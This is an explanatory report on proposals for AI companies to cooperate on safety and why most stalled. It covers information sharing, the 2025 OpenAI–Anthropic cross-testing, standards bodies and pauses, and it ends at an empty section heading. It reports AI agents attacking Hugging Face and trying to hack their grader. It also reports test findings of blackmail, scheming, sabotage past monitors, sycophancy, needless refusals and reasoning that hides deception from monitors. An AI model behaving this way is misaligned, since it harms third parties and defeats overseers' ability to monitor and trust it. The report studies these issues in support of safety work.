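# Proposals for AI companies to cooperate on safety, and why they stalled

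## What cooperation on AI safety means and what companies have been asked to do

Cooperation on AI safety is joint work by rival AI companies to keep their systems from causing serious harm. It can mean as little as publishing a research method for others to copy, or as much as agreeing to stop training new models until everyone's safeguards have caught up. Amanda Askell and colleagues made the academic case for it in 2019, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with a careful rival, and start assisting it, if that rival comes close to human-level AI first. Calls for cooperation have since grown. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development.

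### The companies and what they compete for

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable in existence. OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) are usually named first, followed closely by Meta and SpaceX, whose AI arm makes Grok. It is less clear which other companies qualify, and this matters because a promise among three companies leaves a fourth free to carry on.

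AI companies compete for customers, researchers and money. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a legal paper on how rival developers could work together, Felstead (2025) points to valuations in the billions and rising pay. He cites a Bloomberg report that Meta hired one specialist, Ruoming Pang, from Apple with an offer worth more than $200 million. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that countries also have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems.

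### Why one company's accident concerns the rest

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

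That is one executive's guess, and he runs a competitor of the company that had the accident. But he says similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at his own company, Anthropic, and he wants every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

The public has a stake in AI safety because an agent that breaks out of a test can do harm far from its developer's network. Rivals have a stake because the same kind of failure has occurred at more than one company, so an accident at one is a warning to the others. A bad enough accident would probably also lead to public anger and new rules that affect every developer, including careful ones. This last point is an inference, but it has some support. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* links the growing concern among political and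 industry leaders to rogue agents that have tried, sometimes successfully, to hack businesses and governments.

### Safety as a shared problem

Pre-competitive cooperation is joint work by rival firms on problems they all share, which leaves them free to compete on products. In a well-known case from 1987, fourteen American semiconductor companies, including Intel and IBM, set up a consortium called Sematech to improve the tools and processes that every chip factory needs. The US Defense Department paid about half the costs. The members continued to design and sell rival chips.

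In AI, the shared problem would be how to stop a model from helping someone build a weapon, deceiving its operators or breaking into other people's computers. Companies would pool what they know about this, including their safety evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous. They would keep competing on speed, price and usefulness. Felstead expects each company would still rely on its own strengths, and that joint work would give each a stake in how carefully the others behave. However, a company can free-ride by benefiting from others' safety work without doing its share.

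Safety practices can also spread without any agreement, when companies copy their rivals. Amodei writes that Anthropic has tried to "make safety something on which AI companies compete", which he calls a race to the top. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) gives an example from hiring. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei now wants agreements as well. OpenAI's leaders also credit competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, and in the same essay they propose a starting point for shared safety standards.

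### The forms of cooperation, from loosest to tightest

Felstead lists seven kinds of collaboration between developers but does not rank them. The table below orders them by how much a company would give up by honoring each commitment. It includes one of the seven, jointly building models for safety testing, under pooled resources. "Alignment" in the first row means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend.

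| Form | What the companies do | What each one gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging methods | Share alignment techniques, ways of measuring safety, and good practice | A research lead, where the method has commercial value |
| Incident sharing | Tell rivals or a common body about accidents, near misses, attacks and newly found weaknesses | Secrecy about its own failures |
| Cross-testing | Run safety evaluations on a rival's models | Control over who probes its models, and how |
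| Pooled money or computing power | Pay for safety research together, or share the machines for it | Resources it could have spent on its own products |
| Common standards | Write safety rules and follow them | The freedom to set its own bar |
| Coordinated pause | Stop specified work under the same conditions | Control over its own timetable |

Publishing a method is the simplest way to share it. Anthropic, for instance, has published a redacted version of its August 2026 risk report, which any competitor can read and borrow from without having to give anything in return.

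Sharing incident reports takes more trust, because the useful reports are the ones that embarrass the company sharing them. The closest thing to a standing arrangement is the voluntary information-sharing scheme of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Felstead found very few public details of how the scheme works.

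OpenAI and Anthropic tried cross-testing in 2025. Each ran its internal evaluations on the other's models, and both published their findings. Felstead notes that the models had already been publicly released, so the exercise came too late to catch problems before launch. It also falls short of his definition of cross-testing, which involves standardised tests that the companies develop together.

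The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund pools money to support independent research. Felstead argues that sharing computing power would help smaller developers and keep safety work from losing out when resources are tight.

On 15 September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body, an organisation that writes common safety rules and may test or certify against them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that it would be modelled on the US regulator that oversees brokers and investment firms. That regulator is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that makes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a government agency. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, however, cites people familiar with the plan as saying that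 the three companies were going ahead without government oversight.

A coordinated pause is an agreement by several developers to stop specified work under the same conditions. Felstead summarises a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published in 2023. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and on similar models. The other developers hear about the failure and stop comparable work too. Developers resume only after meeting certain safety thresholds.

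The newest proposal of this kind came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on 22 November 2026. *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* (The Straits Times) reports that he wants developers to commit to common limits that they will not cross until researchers can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The limits would be measured partly by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki's example of a milestone that would lift a limit is a successor to today's technique of monitoring a model's written-out reasoning (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a post on the forum LessWrong).

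Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of model capabilities without stopping it, and a company can do it alone. UA.News reports that Anthropic has delayed the main training stage of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This restraint does not bind other developers, so it is not cooperation.

The ranking is rough, because a pause backed only by public pressure may constrain a company less than a modest standard that somebody checks. Alaga and Schuett outline four versions of their pause, which rely on public pressure, a contract, an auditor shared by the companies, or law. To check compliance, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to a company's systems. Anthropic committed to this on its own in September 2026 and had begun working with such evaluators by November.

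Tighter forms of cooperation also face limits under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between rival firms. Felstead surveys reforms that would give companies a safe harbour, meaning conditions under which they would avoid some or all legal penalties. An antitrust exemption goes further, because it is a statute that removes specified conduct from antitrust law.

### What "stalled" means

A proposal can stall in four ways: a company openly refuses it, the companies agree to a weak version, they adopt it and then let it lapse, or they are still negotiating.

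Amodei has openly refused to pause and has given his reasons. In his September essay, he wrote that the 2023 idea of a pause "made little sense" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much and nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. In November, he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. He still wants to slow down, so his refusal applies only to a halt.

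An agreement is thin if it commits the signatories to little, leaves out important rivals or has no clear means of enforcement. The "Paris call for AI safety and security" of November 2026 is thin in at least the last two ways. Ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it alongside six governments. According to BetaKit, the companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit also reports that Google and Meta have not signed, and that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the promises.

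A lapsed agreement is one that the companies made and then stopped keeping. Examples would be a joint test that was meant to be the first of many but is never repeated, or a shared pledge that one signatory drops from its policy. Lapses are easy to miss because companies have little reason to announce them.

A proposal is still under negotiation when companies say they support it but have not settled its terms or start date. One example is the three-company standards body, which The Information's sources in September hoped would launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Another is Pachocki's plan, for which he named neither a first limit nor a date. In October, Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's newsletter *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, which predicted that it would be hard to get every frontier developer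 to agree.

The AI accord that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed with the Trump administration is hard to classify. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December 2026 the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. It is too early to call the accord thin until those dates pass.

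Companies appear to refuse openly and give reasons only rarely, and more often say nothing. BetaKit, for example, gives no reason for the absence of Google and Meta from the Paris call. They may have disliked the wording or worried about legal exposure, or they may sign later, as the declaration remains open. Motives in such cases have to be inferred, and inferred motives are identified as such below.

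There are three competing explanations for why so much has stalled. The first is that refusing is rational, because each company is, as *Pacing the Frontier* puts it, "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, so all of them may end up in a race to the bottom that none of them wants. The second is that antitrust law, or the fear of it, stops companies from working together when they otherwise would. The third is that joint safety bodies should stall, either because companies and governments can manage the risks without them or because the leading companies would use them to write rules that keep smaller rivals out.

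## Sharing findings and testing each other's models

AI companies have tried the easiest forms of cooperation. Since 2023, rival developers have written papers together, paid into a shared research fund, agreed to warn each other about threats and, once, tested each other's models. They have had much more trouble making any of this a lasting obligation.

### Joint papers and the AI Safety Fund

In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Many models now write out their reasoning on hard problems before they answer. A person or another program can check this text, called a chain of thought, for signs that the model is planning to cheat or deceive. OpenAI (2025) summarises the paper as claiming that such monitoring is fragile but effective. It is fragile because new training methods could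 produce models whose written reasoning is misleading, or models that do not reason in words at all. The paper asked developers to measure how well they can still monitor their models this way, and to consider the results when deciding how to train and release them.

The companies gave up very little, because the recommendations were not binding and the researchers who wrote them could not commit their employers to anything. The recommendations were weak as an agreement between companies, but the idea has lasted, and Pachocki's proposal of November 2026 draws on it.

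The AI Safety Fund is also a limited form of cooperation, because it is small. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in October 2023 with more than $10 million, some of it from philanthropic donors. It gives grants to independent researchers, mainly to develop better ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities. The starting sum is substantial for a university group, but Meta reportedly offered a single researcher, Ruoming Pang, about twenty times as much.

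### The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

On 28 March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that all of its member firms had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks from frontier AI (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). The Forum had spent the previous year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers.

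The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- **Flaws in models.** These include jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and data poisoning (tampering with the material a model learns from).
- **Threats to models.** These are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including who is behind them and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern.** These are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out serious cyberattacks or acting autonomously in dangerous ways.

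Accidents fit this list only partly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed a capability of concern, but rivals would also want to know how OpenAI's safeguards failed and how long it took anyone to notice. The Forum seems to treat such reports as separate. Its February 2026 *Progress Update* listed incident reporting among the related arrangements that were still emerging.

In early trials, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on threats it had detected. The Forum has since set up protocols and a confidential channel for sharing reports, which it says protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law. Neither the announcement nor the update explains who at a rival company receives a report, how quickly it must arrive, or whether the recipient must act on it.

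The update says members have "successfully shared" the information that the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which are requests that could come from either a legitimate scientist or an attacker. The update doesn't say how many reports were shared or give an example of a warning that averted a danger. The Forum runs the scheme and is funded by its members, so it has reason to present the scheme favourably. The Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (May 2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing, which suggests that companies still withhold some information.

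The most specific use of the channel that outsiders have described is to counter distillation, the training of a cheaper model on a stronger model's outputs. The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors* says such a copy could reach 80% to 90% of the original's performance with much less computing power. A marketing blog post titled *Frontier Model Forum*, which cites Bloomberg, dates the cooperation to 6 April 2026 and claims that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share their methods for detecting Chinese copying, along with information about users who broke their terms of service.

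Both accounts are second-hand. If they are right, the channel works when the same outsider harms all the companies. They are weak evidence that a company would use the channel to report its own mistakes, because copying costs all three companies money and reporting it embarrasses none of them.

The Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a preliminary three-tier scheme for deciding how much to share from biological safety tests, and with whom. The scheme is meant to balance openness against the risk of giving people dangerous information.

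All six members signed the agreement and have not abandoned it, so it is the most durable of the efforts described here. But it is limited, because sharing is voluntary and only members can take part. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, is not a member, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. The Forum said in February that it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In June, its executive director still named the same six firms as members in testimony to a US subcommittee (Meserole, 2026).

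Fuller incident sharing remains under negotiation. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that developers who joined the Paris call in November committed to disclosing known risks, and that non-sensitive test results would go into a public directory. The French presidency gave no timetable. Two months earlier, OpenAI had called for common systems to classify, track and report safety incidents, according to Rai's *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (2026).

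### The cross-testing exercise of summer 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own tests on each other's models in early summer 2025 and published the results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which write out a chain of thought. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

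Each company used the other's public API, the interface outside programmers use to send requests to a model. Each also relaxed some of the safety filters that sit outside the model, so that the tests would show how the model itself behaved. iAfrica reported that the companies had exchanged versions with fewer built-in safeguards, but both companies say they gave access to their ordinary public models and relaxed only some of the outer filters.

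Anthropic relied mainly on an automated auditor, a version of Claude that plays a user and invents difficult situations. Starting from 250 prompts, the auditor held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns, and Claude Opus 4 scored the answers. OpenAI used its own tests of whether models follow instructions in the right order of priority, resist jailbreaks, make up facts or scheme. For the jailbreak test, it disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. To test for scheming, it built 13 staged situations with Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, and ran each 100 times. In one, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then finds that using it would produce a much better result.

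| Tester | What the test looked for | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with harmful requests | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with drugs, bombs or planning attacks. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more cautious |
| Anthropic | Flattery and excessive agreement | Every model except o3 struggled to some degree. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially likely to encourage apparent delusions |
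| Anthropic | Needless refusals | o3 scored high in about 4% of extreme test cases, Claude Sonnet 4 in less than 1% |
| Anthropic | Blackmail in a fictional scenario | o3 did it in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1% |
| Anthropic | Sabotage that a monitor fails to notice | Claude models succeeded more often, largely because they coped better with the test software |
| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret | Both Claude models and o3 had perfect scores |
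| OpenAI | Resisting jailbreaks | Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, mostly because of grading errors |
| OpenAI | Making up facts | Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of questions. o3 and o4-mini answered far more but invented more |
| OpenAI | Scheming under pressure | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best overall, with almost no difference between the two companies |

Anthropic concluded that none of the models was egregiously misaligned, though all of them did something worrying in some tests. It rated o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models, and OpenAI reported that Claude was slightly better than o3 at sticking to its developer's instructions when a user pushed against them. These findings are some evidence that rivals can test each other without using the results as advertising, although OpenAI's report repeatedly mentions that its newer model,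 GPT-5, had improved on the weaknesses found.

The companies probably learned as much about their tests from the exercise as about the models. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, and OpenAI's models struggled with it. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of all transcripts. Anthropic also had to modify its blackmail scenario for o3 and o4-mini, so the results for those two models are not comparable with the others. OpenAI found that its automatic grader misgraded every model, but Claude more often, because it counted polite redirections as failures to refuse. OpenAI had also developed most of its scheming tests against its own smaller reasoning models. A company that tests only its own products could easily miss faults like these.

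Access was also uneven. OpenAI could read Claude's written reasoning, but Anthropic could not use tests that depended on reading the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. Researchers from both companies had defended reading models' reasoning as a technique in their joint paper, but only OpenAI could use it in the joint test. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 often avoided words associated with lying even when deceiving someone, whereas o3 tended to state its plan openly, which made it easier to monitor.

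Both companies warned against using the results to rank models, because the test situations were artificial and each team knew its own models much better than the other's. Anthropic had tested models through the API and could not say how ChatGPT, which has further instructions and filters, would behave. Felstead complained that the tests came after launch, but Anthropic was reassured that the models had already been in use for some time without major surprises.

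In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI's programmers had broken its terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. OpenAI told Wired that evaluating rivals' systems is standard practice in the industry, and that the decision was disappointing because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models had finished in early July, so the dispute does not seem to have interrupted them.

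The exercise is best classed as lapsed, since neither company appears to have announced a second round. OpenAI called the tests fairly straightforward to run and wrote about making "future iterations" easier through standardised tools. Anthropic welcomed the precedent but expected such efforts to remain a small part of its safety testing, because they demanded "substantial logistical investment". It preferred to publish its test materials for anyone to use, which helps more developers and requires no negotiation with a competitor.

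### The legally binding pact

OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a contract to test each other's models, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, published by The Information on 21 September 2026. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models to look for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour, and neither would have kept the other's data. The data condition would presumably have eased fears of distillation, since a tester who can query a model at length can also collect material for copying it.

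A binding contract would have gone further than the pilot, but the companies would still have tested each other's models only after release. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, relays a report that the draft excluded unreleased models and that the companies and their lawyers had held the discussions "earlier this year".

Accounts differ on whether the companies were still negotiating by September. Rai wrote that they were and that the details might change, and Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* also described the talks in the present tense. Ehsan (2026), citing a summary on The AI Daily Brief, writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the deal reached the contract stage and was then "abandoned for unknown reasons".

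All of these articles retell the same report, and the second version fits it better. The Information's headline says the companies "neared" a deal, and its opening lines place the idea in the "recent past", before the cybersecurity incidents of 2026. The pact had probably already failed when most readers first heard of it. It therefore belongs with the lapses, although it was only a draft and never took effect.

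Nobody has publicly explained why it failed. Ehsan, who writes for investors, suspects that lawyers were the reason. He argues that a company that shows a rival where its model breaks is hurt commercially right away, while the safety benefit is spread across everyone. He also points to liability, since if a rival warns a company in writing about a danger and the company releases the model anyway, the warning could become evidence in court. A company can avoid receiving such warnings by staying out of cross-testing. This is plausible, but he is guessing at the motive.

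### Musk's proposal to test models before release

Musk wants rivals to test each other's models before release. In an interview with The Economist in July 2026, he suggested that the leading companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security, and give each other a week or two of early access to new models. The government would step in only if a company failed to deal with a problem a rival had flagged. As Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, members of the Frontier Model Forum do not share unreleased models, so early access would go well beyond their existing agreement.

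Musk expanded on the idea at the All-In Summit, a business conference in Los Angeles, on 14 September. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reports that he wanted xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies to take part. Each would run its own tests on the others' models for problems such as deliberate deception and help with biological or nuclear weapons. According to Infobae's *Elon Musk destaca a Anthropic frente a OpenAI* (2026), a company that found a flaw could warn the public if the developer did not fix it. Musk thinks the threat of civil or criminal claims would then deter the developer from ignoring the warning.

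Cross-testing is appealing because competitors have both the skill to find faults and a reason to look hard for them. Musk admits the method is imperfect but thinks it would make finding problems far more likely. According to Ehsan, Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months".

The same rivalry could also lead a company to exaggerate a minor flaw to delay a competitor's launch, and Musk does not seem to have said who would decide whether a warning was fair. Two weeks is also short. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic needed several weeks to run their tests and about seven more to publish the results, partly because they first exchanged them to avoid misunderstandings. A quicker scheme would need tests that work reliably on everyone's models, and the 2025 exercise showed that these did not yet exist.

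Musk said in September that his rivals had not accepted the proposal, but none of them seems to have rejected it publicly. Of the four outcomes, "still under negotiation" is the closest fit, though there is little sign that talks are taking place.

### Where cross-testing stood in December 2026

Neither the pact nor Musk's plan appears to have produced an agreement by early December. Some companies may be cooperating privately. In September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, but InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that he gave no details.

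In public, the companies have turned to outside assessors instead. The signatories of the Trump administration's accord include every American company on Musk's list. The White House statement on their December meeting, as reported by CNA, adds board committee reviews to the auditors and internal standards but does not mention companies testing each other's models.

OpenAI had already signed agreements in November with four independent evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, they may see source code, training data and versions of a model saved during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will also examine some unreleased models. Anthropic had none of this access in 2025, and the draft pact would not have provided access to unreleased models. OpenAI can show these evaluators more with less commercial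 risk because none of them sells a competing model.

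## Common standards and industry bodies

The evaluators now working with OpenAI and Anthropic have no common standard for judging models because each company still writes its own. People in the industry have been trying for more than ten years to create a shared institution that could set a common standard.

### Early attempts, 2015 to 2024

The earliest known attempt was a safety council at DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes its first meeting, held at SpaceX in 2015 and attended by Google executives and Musk, who was a member. Musk's chief of staff at the time told Isaacson that Musk left convinced Google would do nothing to limit its own power. This is one side's account, and Musk helped found a rival, OpenAI, by the end of that year. The council belonged to a single company, had no known power over it, and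 does not seem to have published anything.

In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that also admits universities, charities and news organisations. Apple joined a few months later. The Partnership writes voluntary guidance for its members, for example on labelling AI-generated video. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020 because it had seen no sign that the Partnership was changing how its corporate members behaved.

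Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI formed a narrower group, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. Only frontier developers may join, and they must show a "strong commitment" to safety, for which the founders set no measurable test. Their joint announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, which, read literally, excludes every model that already existed.

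The Forum's founders planned to identify good practice, build a public library of tests and set up secure channels for sharing information. They also promised an advisory board, a charter and an executive board. They did not propose that the Forum inspect members, penalise them or delay their releases.

Meta and Amazon's cloud business were absent from the Forum's launch. In ITPro's *Big Tech AI alliance has ‘almost zero’ chance of achieving goals*, Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, doubted that "a group of diehard competitors" would find a common solution and apply it to all their models. Amazon and Meta have since joined, and the Forum has produced a safety fund and an information-sharing agreement. But so far Litan has been right about the lack of a common solution. The Forum was founded partly to make standardised evaluations possible, yet two years later OpenAI and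 Anthropic were still testing each other's models with software each had built for its own.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more demanding of companies but created no institution. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, signed them at a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep the risks below them. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The signatories also agreed to protect unreleased models from theft and to encourage outsiders to look for flaws.

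The signatories have in effect promised to stop under certain conditions, but each company sets its own thresholds and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them. Two signatories could find the same danger in their models and reach opposite conclusions about whether to stop, without either breaking its promise. A standards body could prevent this by setting one threshold for everyone and measuring models against it.

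### Hassabis's proposal

By the summer of 2026 the US government had begun to intervene but had no settled procedure. In May the White House drafted an executive order that would give federal agencies up to 90 days with the most powerful models before release. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that technology companies pushed to cut this to 14 days, and that the draft expressly ruled out compulsory approval.

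Trump cancelled the signing anyway. Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that David Sacks, who had been advising Trump on AI, talked him out of it in a last-minute call. Trump later signed a voluntary order without a ceremony, Fortune (2026) reported in early June.

That month the administration also froze Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, overnight with an export-control order. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no rules to follow, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hoping to avoid a similar freeze, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government had vetted.

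Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". He had already spent months briefing the administration, rival companies and European officials on a plan of his own, which he published on 14 July. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for US brokers. It would work roughly as follows:

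1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold. Any model that reaches the threshold counts as frontier-class, whatever country it comes from and whether or not the public can download it. Other models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, are exempt.
2. The developer submits its model up to 30 days before release. At first it does so voluntarily.
3. The body tests whether the model can help with cyberattacks or biological threats, and whether it tries to deceive people or get round its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is involved.
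4. Once the tests have proved "effective and robust", every frontier-class model has to pass them before its developer can deploy it in the United States.
5. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the frontier developers.

Industry would probably pay most of the body's costs, which Hassabis expects to be substantial because it would need first-rate researchers and a lot of computing power. He told Axios that independent experts should hold most of the board seats. The companies would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

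The fourth step matters most, because it would turn a voluntary service into a regulator. Hassabis writes that it "could quickly follow", but does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough, or by when. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who leads the safety non-profit LawZero, accepted the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary scheme. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Bengio also wanted a precise timetable for making it mandatory, and independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

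Kahn writes that companies would submit models at least 30 days before release, but Hassabis's own words are "up to 30 days". Under that wording, a developer could submit its model the day before launch and still comply.

FINRA is also more demanding than the voluntary first stage of Hassabis's proposal. US law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join FINRA, which can fine, suspend or expel its members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's financial markets regulator, supervises it. According to Kahn, the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. A compulsory version of Hassabis's body would therefore probably need either the involvement of the SEC, which has little expertise in AI, or a new law.

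Even with legal authority, FINRA has been lenient at times. When it gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none in the first year. A consultancy that advises securities lawyers thought at least 13 deserved the label. Brad Bennett, a former enforcement chief, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to follow the rules.

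Hassabis's rivals Altman and Musk both called his plan thoughtful. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and even Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. Amodei wanted something stronger, a federal agency with the power to block model releases from its first day. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares this proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration. None of the executives who praised Hassabis's plan seems to have promised to submit a model by a particular date.

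Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of 2026. He thought it would take months.

### The draft White House order

For a few weeks this looked possible. Bloomberg reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, with the SEC in charge, and that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. Officials then circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for the makers of the most advanced models. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes the draft, based on accounts from two people who had seen it.

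On 28 August, Hess (2026) reported in *US still pinning down AI approach* that progress on the order had stalled. A week later, the administration was still considering two options. One was a body like FINRA, funded by the companies it would oversee. The other was a voluntary ratings scheme like the one the Motion Picture Association runs for films. Constantin (2026) points out in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that both would leave the industry in charge.

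Constantin sees this as part of a pattern in which binding reviews become voluntary after companies contact the government. The order that Trump cancelled in May does not quite fit, because it was already voluntary. Sacks had objected that officials might one day make it mandatory. This suggests that a voluntary scheme can meet opposition merely because it might lead to a binding one, and Hassabis intended his to do so.

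Accounts of why the order stalled differ in emphasis. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article for the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, 李 blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Constantin cites a Politico report that Zuckerberg also raised concerns with Trump by phone in the week of 17 August. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) writes instead that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration.

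Both writers retell the same article in The Information, and both explanations could be true. Bessent and Wiles had already lost one argument in May, after a call from one of Trump's allies. Opposition from two of the country's most valuable companies would have made the next one harder to win. But nobody has shown that Zuckerberg's call changed Trump's mind, and the timing alone does not prove it.

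The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to find consensus in the industry before the government got involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. If that consensus had to include Meta and Nvidia, which disliked the idea, the two companies could hold it up by withholding their agreement.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

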